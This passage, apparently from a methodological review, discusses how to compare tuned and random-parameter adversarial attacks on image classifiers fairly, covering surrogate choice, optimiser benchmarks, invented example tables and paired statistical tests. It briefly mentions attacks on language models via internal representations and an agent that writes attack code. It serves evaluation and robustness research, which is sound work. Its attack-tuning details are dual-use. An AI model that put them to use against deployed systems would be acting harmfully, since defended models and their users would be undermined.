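Li and colleagues used separate images for tuning but scored each candidate layer against models that also appear in their main results. They then repeated the comparison on 15 unseen models, where most of the large differences remained but some small ones did not. For example, the ILA++ method beat the strong combination by 0.9 points on the models used for tuning but lost to it by 0.3 points on the unseen ones. Selection bias may explain the reversal, or the unseen models may respond differently.

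The choice of images seems to matter less than the choice of models. Zheng and colleagues reran their comparison on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image from each class. The rankings stayed the same and the scores varied little. This supports the common practice of testing on 1,000 images, but the reruns used only ImageNet, so they don't show how the attacks would do on a different dataset.

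### Which targets go into the average

An average over many targets can hide large reversals. The table groups some of Wang and colleagues' results by type of target, excluding the surrogate, ResNet-50. EMI-FGSM averages gradients from several points along its previous direction. The patch-wise attack spreads part of each pixel's change to its neighbours. GRA is a later gradient-based attack.

| Attack | 3 convolutional networks | 4 vision transformers | 5 defences |
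|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| Patch-wise attack | 64.0% | 19.8% | 42.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.9% | 44.4% | 40.6% |
| GRA | 83.3% | 63.0% | 56.6% |

GRA was the strongest of these attacks on every type of target, so at least some leads hold across architectures. Others don't, such as EMI-FGSM's lead over VMI-FGSM, which was 12 points on convolutional networks but became a deficit of about two on transformers. The patch-wise attack was much stronger than MI-FGSM on convolutional networks and defences but slightly weaker on transformers, so it would rank lower in a benchmark with more transformers.

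Architecture only roughly predicts which models respond alike. Zheng and colleagues transferred attacks among 12 models from four families, two convolutional and two based on transformers. Attacks usually transferred well within a family, but they also transferred well between the convolutional ConvNeXt models and the Swin transformers. Whether two models were vulnerable to similar perturbations predicted transfer better than architecture did.

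### How the target's training changes the ranking

*RobustBlack* compared attacks on two ResNet-50 models, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, TI-FGSM, which blurs the gradient to make smoother perturbations, ranked tenth of 11 attacks on the ordinary model and second on the adversarially trained one. It was about five points weaker than MI-FGSM on the ordinary model (83.5% against 88.8%) and about five points stronger on the adversarially trained one (15.6% against 10.5%). With 5,000 test images, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

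At the smaller budget of 4/255, success on the defended model was too low to rank the attacks reliably. LGV was the strongest attack on the ordinary model, at 90.1%, but *RobustBlack* lists its success on the defended model as 1.33% in one table and 2.92% in another. LGV would rank tenth of 11 with the lower figure and second with the higher one. Square, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, was the strongest attack on the defended model. It succeeded on 16% of images using up to 1,000 queries per image, while no other attack exceeded 5%. Square uses feedback, so it is not a random-parameter control, but its success shows how badly attacks built on a surrogate's gradients can fail when the target was trained differently.

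*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) studies this dependence from the defender's side and considers how to tune the target's training settings to resist both transfer and query attacks. Testing attack parameters on only one trained copy of each architecture leaves out this variation. Differences in training also affect surrogates. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture, but when Li and colleagues added a method called SE to their strong combination, attacks made with these surrogates reduced the targets' average accuracy to 35.9%, 18.6% and 24.7%, respectively.

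The attacker's goal can affect results as much as the choice of target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested transfer attacks in three settings: the usual untargeted goal with a budget of 16/255, a particular wrong label with the same budget, and a particular wrong label with a budget of 4/255. Transfer success dropped substantially in the two stricter settings, even where success on the surrogate stayed high. A method's lead in the first setting may therefore not hold in the others.

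### When a robust surrogate helps

The choice of surrogate is an attack parameter, and recent studies appear to disagree about its effect. In *RobustBlack*, replacing an ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one reduced success on the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 points on average but raised it by about six points on defended targets. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), by contrast, found that adversarially trained surrogates consistently gave stronger transfer attacks.

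*RobustBlack* used a perturbation budget of 4/255, while *Defense That Attacks* allowed 16 brightness steps. Results by Li and colleagues suggest that this difference explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. The table gives the average accuracy of ordinary targets when the surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained either ordinarily or adversarially.

| Attack | Budget | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
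|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 8/255 | 87.8% | 47.5% |
| I-FGSM | 16/255 | 77.0% | 15.2% |
| Strong combination | 8/255 | 35.7% | 43.0% |
| Strong combination | 16/255 | 15.3% | 9.7% |

With the strong combination, the adversarially trained surrogate made the attack weaker at 8/255 and stronger at 16/255. With I-FGSM, it made the attack much stronger at both budgets. The surrogate's degree of robustness probably matters too. The one in this table was only slightly robust by current standards, whereas *RobustBlack* used a much more robust one.

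Among surrogates that are already defended, extra robustness may make little difference to transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to a white-box attack. It then used a representative from each tenth of the ranking as the surrogate for nine attacks on the other defended models. The surrogate's robustness did not significantly affect transfer. This fits with *RobustBlack*, which compared a defended surrogate with an undefended one.

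*RobustBlack* also found that an attack can remove its surrogate's robustness. Before attacking, LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects several versions of it. When LGV started from a robust network, all ten versions that the researchers checked had 0% robust accuracy. Another attack, GHOST, makes small random changes to the network's skip connections, and its versions kept 52% robust accuracy on average. The robust surrogate therefore helped GHOST much more than LGV on defended targets. So two attacks reported with the same surrogate may use very different models.

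### Seven optimisers on two datasets

Most of these benchmarks compare whole attacks, which makes it hard to isolate the optimiser. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, instead gave seven optimisers the same task. Each one searched for a perturbation $\delta$ that would raise the score

$$-\log p_y(x+\delta) - \alpha\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2,$$

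where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the correct class. The first term rewards perturbations that reduce this probability, and the second penalises large perturbations, with $\alpha$ setting the weight of the penalty. No pixel value could change by more than $\epsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

The optimisers were a classical evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution (DE, JADE, SADE and SHADE), and two other population methods, Grey Wolf and INFO. All ran at their library's default settings, with 500 candidates per round and at most 500 rounds. Zarzecki and Arabas tested them on a CIFAR-10 model at three values of $\epsilon$ (0.01, 0.1 and 0.2) and five penalty weights from 0 to 100. They reported results on an ImageNet model for the same values of $\epsilon$, with penalty weights of 0 and 0.1.

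They call the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, the single most decisive factor for success on CIFAR-10. At 0.01, the optimisers succeeded on at most about 5% of CIFAR-10 images and no ImageNet images. At 0.2, most of them succeeded on more than half of the images in each dataset. Because $\epsilon$ is the attack's budget, this result is not evidence about tuning. The two larger values tested, 0.1 (about 26/255) and 0.2 (51/255), are also unusually high.

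With the budget held at 0.1, the penalty weight also had a large effect, as the success rates in the table show.

| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 | ImageNet, α = 0 | ImageNet, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithm | 25% | 61% | 82% | 52% | 34% | 55% | 90% |
| DE | 29% | 60% | 49% | 49% | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| JADE | 27% | 51% | 53% | 48% | 44% | 55% | 80% |
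| SADE | 29% | 38% | 34% | 31% | 35% | 55% | 80% |
| SHADE | 26% | 40% | 57% | 39% | 38% | 55% | 80% |
| Grey Wolf | 1% | 32% | 65% | 66% | 65% | 10% | 90% |
| INFO | 26% | 26% | 23% | 25% | 21% | 50% | 50% |

The best optimiser on CIFAR-10 depended on the penalty weight. The evolutionary algorithm did best at weights of 0.1 and 1, and Grey Wolf at 10 and 100. A study that fixed the weight at 0.1 would rank Grey Wolf second to last. Using one weight for every optimiser makes the protocol uniform, but it favours the optimisers that suit that weight.

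#### A random control hidden in the results

The runs without a penalty are close to a random control. Every optimiser started from random perturbations, and Zarzecki and Arabas recorded how long each successful run took to find its first success. With $\alpha = 0$, this averaged 1.0 on CIFAR-10, with no variation, for every optimiser that succeeded at all. Whether that figure counts single queries or rounds of 500 candidates, the optimisers had received hardly any feedback by then.

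The size of the perturbations supports this reading. Uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a root-mean-square size of about 0.058, and the successful perturbations averaged 0.057 for the evolutionary algorithm and 0.056 for INFO. These two optimisers each succeeded on about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images, probably with perturbations that were still almost plain noise.

With a penalty, most optimisers found some of their successes much later, and the evolutionary algorithm's success rate rose from 25% to as much as 82%. Guided search may account for much of that increase. Without a penalty, however, hundreds of further rounds produced no new successes, which is odd because the optimisers could still lower the probability of the correct class. Those runs may have stopped early or contained a fault. Until someone explains this, the increase is weak evidence of how much guided search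 helps.

#### How far the results carry over

Zarzecki and Arabas report that the ranking of the optimisers was stable across datasets and that attacks were uniformly easier on ImageNet, but their tables only partly support this. At a budget of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1, Grey Wolf came sixth of seven on CIFAR-10 and tied for first on ImageNet. At a budget of 0.01, a few attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 and none did on ImageNet.

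Neither exception is strong evidence, because the samples appear to be very small. The success rates move in steps of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and five points on ImageNet, which suggests about 77 and 20 images. Grey Wolf's lead over DE on ImageNet would then be only two images. An attack that succeeds on 2.6% of images would also have a better than even chance of failing on all 20. The study also used a different model for each dataset, so differences between the two sets of results could come from the images or the network.

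Penalty weights are not directly comparable between the two datasets, because the penalty adds up the changes to all pixel values and an ImageNet image here has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Under the printed formula, the same weight penalises the same average change 49 times as heavily on ImageNet. (The reported scores fit a version without the square, for which the factor is seven.) Dividing the penalty by the number of pixel values would make the weights comparable, so that a rerun could test whether the best weight for one dataset also works on the other.

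## How to run and report the two controls

Most of the comparisons so far were unequal in some way. The baseline ran at its default settings, random search had fewer trials, or one of the controls was missing. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by making their decisions in a fixed order:

1. Fix the threat model, including the perturbation budget and the attacker's knowledge.
2. Write down the range of every parameter and the distribution of the random draws before any testing.
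3. Tune the fixed baseline too.
4. Give random and guided search equal trials, queries and computation, and count the cost of any training.
5. Choose all settings on inputs and models that play no part in the test.
6. Freeze the settings.
7. Run the test once and report every result.

### Settling the rules before the search

Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Claims about tuning also need a threat model, so that the search cannot simply raise the perturbation budget. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) included the budget in its tuning and tried eight values for each norm. It attacks language models by changing the numbers that represent a request inside the model, and these changes don't have to be invisible to people. In an image attack, the same procedure would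 mix the gain from tuning with the gain from a larger budget, which makes the task easier.

The plan for the random draws should be precise enough for someone else to repeat. For example, each draw might select one of four losses with equal probability, a relative step size on a logarithmic scale from 1/1000 to 1, and 20, 50 or 100 steps. The plan should also cover runs that crash or exceed their time limit. Counting them as failed trials is fairest, because replacing them without counting them would give extra trials to the search that fails this way more often.

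Pilot runs can help set the ranges, but they should use only the tuning data, and the study should count the compute they use. In the AITL study, Yuan and colleagues narrowed the random control's pool after seeing which transformations the learned attack used most often, so the control was no longer independent of the tuning.

### A fixed baseline worth beating

The fixed baseline should be the single setting with the best average result on the tuning data, and it should stay the same for every test image and model. A paper can also report the library default, since many people will use it.

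In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) tuned the attacks they compared theirs against unusually carefully. Their query attack raises or lowers every pixel by the full budget and searches for the best pattern, starting with large blocks and splitting them into smaller ones. Its only parameter is the initial block size. The two rival attacks, NES and Bandits, estimate the gradient from the model's responses and have several parameters each. On CIFAR-10, Moon and colleagues searched a grid of 135 parameter combinations for each rival.

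Moon and colleagues also retuned both rivals, Bandits and NES, when they cut the budget on ImageNet from 0.05 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best step size for both rivals fell from 0.01 to 0.001, so keeping the old value would probably have made them look weaker than they were. After this tuning, the new attack succeeded on 81.3% of images at the smaller budget, compared with 72.4% for Bandits and 48.2% for NES. Moon and colleagues do not report using separate images for tuning, but any selection bias would have raised the rivals' scores, so it cannot explain the new attack's lead.

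### Counting the cost of both searches

Giving each search the same number of trials doesn't make the comparison fair if some trials take more time or compute than others. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for attacks on language models, records the number of forward passes, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations. Which search looks more efficient can depend on which of these is used. Random trials can all run at once, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. A Bayesian optimiser takes time to fit its statistical model, which a count of forward passes leaves out.

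The toolbox also separates the cost of finding an attack from the cost of sampling answers with it. Tuning studies need a similar split. If choosing the settings costs $S$ and attacking one image costs $A$, the cost per image over $n$ images is

$$A + \frac{S}{n}.$$

AITL's training took about 10,000 attacks, which adds ten attacks per image over 1,000 test images but only 0.01 per image over a million. In a study with 1,000 test images, the random control should therefore get the same extra computation, for example to search for good chains beforehand. Papers should report $S$ and $A$ separately so that readers can work out the computation per image for any number of images.

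Attacks that combine several settings should also be compared using the same total number of queries. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) fixes this total and divides it among the attacks in a combination. By the same rule, if a tuned attack may try three settings on each test image, the random control should also try three.

A method can also lead at one level of computation and not at another. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) plots accuracy against computation on three image datasets. Its new attack had its largest lead over I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD when computation was scarce, so comparing them only at a low level of computation would have exaggerated its general advantage.

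### Freezing the settings

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) is a good model for freezing the settings before further tests. It covers attacks with an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of all changes to an image. Such an attack can use most of its budget on a few pixels, and the paper examines how often it would still succeed if no pixel value could change by more than a cap.

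They ran three attacks without a cap and at six caps, from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each attack and model, they selected the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. On undefended models at the main budgets, all 18 selected caps were 32/255 or tighter. They froze the caps before running seven further checks, such as giving the attacks more steps or restarts. They also recalculated the caps with thresholds of 90% and 99%, but did not use the new values in any other experiment.

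The settings were frozen, but the checks used images from the same sets that had determined the caps. On ImageNet, one attack on ResNet-50 passed the 95% threshold by only three images out of 766. A fresh set of images could easily have led to a different cap.

The study also doesn't test tuning, because the cap is a constraint on the perturbation and not an attack parameter, but it does show how a weak baseline can distort a result. Every perturbation that obeys a cap is also allowed without one, so a perfect attack could never do better with a cap. Yet one attack on the transformer ViT-B/16 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25% with the selected cap of 4/255. The success rate with the selected cap was 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate observed. Shirian and colleagues report both figures.

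*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), by two of the same researchers, lists what each matched pair of attack runs shared: the image and its label, the total budget, the per-pixel limits, the random seed, the set of test images and, where possible, the starting perturbation. It labels its comparisons with differently configured attacks as descriptive.

"Test once" means that researchers cannot use the test results to choose new settings after the freeze. If they find a bug, they can fix it and repeat the test, but they should rerun every method and report the fix and the repeat.

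### Reporting the random settings

For every dataset and model architecture, a paper should report the fixed result, the mean and spread of the random results, the best of the $N$ random results, the tuned result and the seeds. Reporting only the best random result hides how much it depends on $N$. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found that the best of many training runs kept improving as the number of runs grew, so figures from research teams that report only their best run are not comparable.

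Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend plotting the expected best result against the number of trials. The plot needs no new experiments. Suppose a researcher has tried $N$ random settings and sorted their success rates from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_N$. The estimated best of $k$ draws is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{k}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{k}\right].$$

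The bracket is the probability that setting $i$ is the best of the $k$ draws. With invented success rates of 58%, 61%, 64%, 66% and 69%, the formula gives 63.6% for one draw, which is the mean, 65.8% for two and 67.8% for five. The last figure is below the observed maximum of 69% because the formula allows the same setting to be drawn more than once.

Other formulas avoid this downward bias. However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three formulas and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. A paper should state which formula it used and end the curve at the number of trials it ran.

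The conclusion can change along the curve as the number of trials increases. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each for two text classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the neural network was better with more. Similarly, a tuned attack might beat the best of ten random settings but lose to the best of 100.

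To keep selection bias out of the curve, the researcher should sort the settings by their scores on the tuning images but use their scores on the test images as the $v_i$. This requires running all $N$ settings on the test images, though the researcher does not use the test scores to choose between them.

If the attacker chooses settings separately for each input, the curve should show the share of images that at least one of $k$ settings breaks. For an image that $m$ of the $N$ settings broke, the probability that a random group of $k$ different settings includes at least one of those $m$ is

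$$1-\binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

If an attack succeeded on an image with only two of 50 settings, ten of the 50 settings drawn at random have a 36% chance of including at least one of those two. Averaging these probabilities over all images gives the curve.

#### Showing the spread

Moon and colleagues show how to present the spread of results over settings. One of their plots shows the success rate and average number of queries for each setting as a point. Another shows the mean success rate over all settings at every query limit, with a band for the standard deviation. The spread was smaller for their attack than for Bandits at every limit. With these plots, readers can see what a typical setting achieves as well as the best one.

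However, the comparison of spreads depends on the ranges of parameter values tried. Moon and colleagues tried three block sizes for their own attack, the largest four times the smallest. For Bandits they tried 27 combinations of three parameters, two of which varied by a factor of 100. A narrower range would probably have reduced Bandits' spread. They also took the values from a grid, whereas a random-parameter control would use the same plots with randomly drawn values.

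Average query counts can mislead too, because an attack that breaks difficult images usually needs many queries for them. Moon and colleagues therefore also compared the attacks on only the images that NES, the weakest attack, had broken. On CIFAR-10, their attack averaged 247 queries for these images and Bandits averaged 520.

### A model table

The table shows invented results for two datasets and two kinds of target model. Each row compares the tuned setting with the best of 50 random settings on 1,000 test images. "Won only by" counts the images that one attack broke and the other did not. The last column gives the difference in percentage points with its 95% interval.

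| Dataset and target | Fixed | Random: mean (standard deviation) | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Tuned | Won only by tuned / random | Tuned minus best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 66% | 62% (3) | 67% | 69% | 71% | 60 / 40 | +2.0 ± 2.0 |
| A, transformer | 44% | 37% (4) | 43% | 46% | 40% | 30 / 90 | −6.0 ± 2.1 |
| B, convolutional | 58% | 53% (4) | 59% | 62% | 74% | 150 / 30 | +12.0 ± 2.5 |
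| B, transformer | 35% | 31% (3) | 36% | 38% | 36% | 40 / 60 | −2.0 ± 2.0 |

Averaged over the four rows, the tuned attack leads the best random setting by 1.5 points because one large win outweighs its losses on both transformers. Someone who wants to attack a transformer should use the random setting, but a paper that reported only the average would hide this. The average also depends on which targets the researcher happened to include. Without dataset B, the tuned attack would trail by two points on average.

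Pooling the images can be worse if the datasets differ in size. In the study by Shirian and colleagues, the success rates come from 9,497 images for one CIFAR-10 model and 766 for one ImageNet model, so the CIFAR-10 model would count 12 times as much in a pooled rate. The researchers reported each model separately and kept undefended and adversarially trained models apart. The median selected cap was 8/255 for the undefended models and 64/255 for the adversarially trained ones, so a combined figure would have described neither group well.

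The notes to such a table should give the parameter ranges, the cost of each search and the number of seeds.

### Comparing two attacks on the same images

In the first row of the model table, the tuned setting broke 710 of 1,000 images and the best random setting broke 690. They agreed on most of the images:

| | Random setting succeeded | Random setting failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuned setting succeeded** | 650 | 60 |
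| **Tuned setting failed** | 40 | 250 |

The results differed on 100 images. The tuned setting won 60 of these and lost 40, so it leads by 20 images, or 2.0 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each item. For results that are either success or failure, with $b$ items won only by one attack, $c$ won only by the other and $n$ items in total, his formula is approximately

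$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The standard error here is $\sqrt{99.6}/1000$, or 1.0 percentage point. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the lead is 2.0 ± 2.0 points.

Treating the two success rates as if they came from separate samples of 1,000 images would give

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71\times0.29}{1000}+\frac{0.69\times0.31}{1000}} \approx 0.0205,$$

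and an interval of 2.0 ± 4.0 points. The interval is twice as wide because this calculation allows for one attack having received easier images than the other, which cannot happen when both attack the same images.

Readers cannot calculate the paired interval from the two success rates alone. If the tuned setting had won 200 images and lost 180, the rates would still be 71% and 69%, but the interval would be 2.0 ± 3.8. A paper should therefore report the number of wins and losses or release the result for each image.

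#### A borderline result

Before rounding, the paired interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points, so it barely excludes zero. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 if each of the 100 images were equally likely to go either way. *evalci* (2026), a software library, uses exact probabilities when the results differ on fewer than 25 items and an approximation with a small correction otherwise. For 60 against 40, that approximation gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The interval and the test disagree because they use slightly different approximations. Neither supports a confident claim that the tuned setting is better, but a true lead of three or four points is also quite possible.

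The researcher would need about 2,000 images for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point lead at the usual significance threshold, assuming the results still differed on 10% of the images. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this kind of interval with fewer than a few hundred items, because the bell-curve approximation behind it can fail.

In a real example, Shirian and colleagues ran an attack five times on 700 ImageNet images, with and without a cap of 64/255, and kept the result with the highest loss for each image. Both versions broke 643 images, the capped version alone broke another 18, the uncapped version alone broke another four, and neither broke the remaining 35. The capped version's lead is again 2.0 points, but the interval is about ± 1.3 and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0043. The evidence is stronger than in the invented example because the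 two versions disagreed on far fewer images.

### Many targets

Testing many targets makes a false positive more likely. If a tuned attack is no better than the random control on any of 20 targets, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test gives a p-value below 0.05 is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It remains valid when all the tests use the same images, though it can then be stricter than necessary. In the model table, the correction raises the first row's p-value from 0.057 to 0.23. The tuned attack's loss on dataset A's transformer is still clear, because its corrected p-value is below one in a million.

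The number of tests should include every target the researcher tried, not only those in the final table. A single main comparison named in advance needs no correction. For example, *MRI-Eval* (2026), which compares language models on questions about medical scanners, multiplied the p-values for nine question categories by nine and left the overall comparison between each pair of models uncorrected.

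Comparing the fixed, random and tuned results also adds tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a joint test for several systems on the same items, which is equivalent to the paired test for two systems. The joint test can show that at least one of the three results differs from the others, but paired comparisons are still needed to show which one.

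### Variation between seeds

The paired interval applies to one tuned setting and one random setting. Another run of the same optimiser may find a different setting, so a claim about the optimiser requires repeating the whole search with new seeds. Repeating only the final attack would measure variation from its random starting points but not from the search.

Suppose five complete searches lead the random control by 2.0, −1.0, 3.5, 0.5 and 1.0 points. The average lead is 1.2 points, but with only five searches the 95% interval is ± 2.1. That interval includes zero, so the results do not establish that the optimiser helps, although the first search alone would have suggested a two-point lead. A paper should also report that the optimiser lost to the random control once. If all five searches used the same test images, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of images.

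Random search needs the same number of repeats, each with a new set of $N$ draws. If the attack itself uses randomness, the tuned and random versions should use matching seeds, as Shirian and colleagues did for their runs with and without the cap. This removes some of the random variation from the difference between the two versions.

The same image tends to be easy or hard under every seed, so five seeds on 1,000 images do not give 5,000 independent results. Miller advises averaging the results for each item before calculating the standard error. Related items cause the same problem. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, he found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

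### Strongest attack or equal effort

The best-known advice on testing with adversarial attacks seems to conflict with equal effort. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack. They also recommend choosing the stronger setting when unsure, checking that doubling the number of steps no longer helps, trying several random starting points (ten have proved effective), and reporting every setting and how it was found.

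In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied 13 published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Almost all of these defences had already faced attacks meant to be adapted to them. Tramèr and colleagues argue that people must design such attacks by hand for each defence, and that no automated tool can replace this. AutoAttack, the strongest automated attack at the time, had been tried on four of the 13 and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely.

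One of their cases shows why more tuning may not be enough. The defence used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. The original test's loss rewarded raising the scores of detectors that did not affect the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a new loss that targeted one wrong class at a time, and robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts then lowered it by only about one point. A search over steps and restarts with the old loss would probably have missed most of the improvement.

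Their claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated predates language-model agents that can write new attack code, like the one in *Claudini*. The claim is now too strong as a general rule, but it still applies to optimisers that only choose from a fixed list of settings.

Attacks need equal computation in a test of a tuning method, but not in a test of a defence. A test of a defence estimates the model's accuracy under the strongest permitted attack. Each added attack can only lower the estimate, and a success counts however researchers found it, so giving one attack a hundred times more computation than another does no harm. A test of a tuning method estimates how much the method contributes. If the tuned attack gets more steps or restarts than the random control, the extra computation alone may explain its higher score.

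The same experiment can measure the effect of tuning and evaluate the model's defences. In the worked example, the tuned setting led the random one by 2.0 points at equal effort. Between them, the two settings broke 750 of the 1,000 images, so an evaluation of the model's defences against a white-box attacker should report a robust accuracy of at most 25%, rather than the 29% from the tuned setting alone. Adding the other 49 random settings could lower this figure further.

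Both attacks should get enough effort as well as equal effort. If both stop well short of their full strength, the result may not apply to a serious attacker. In the study by Shirian and colleagues, the capped attack's lead over the uncapped one fell from 4.0 points after one run each to 2.0 after five. A tuning study should likewise repeat its comparison at several levels of effort, up to the point where doubling the steps no longer helps either attack.
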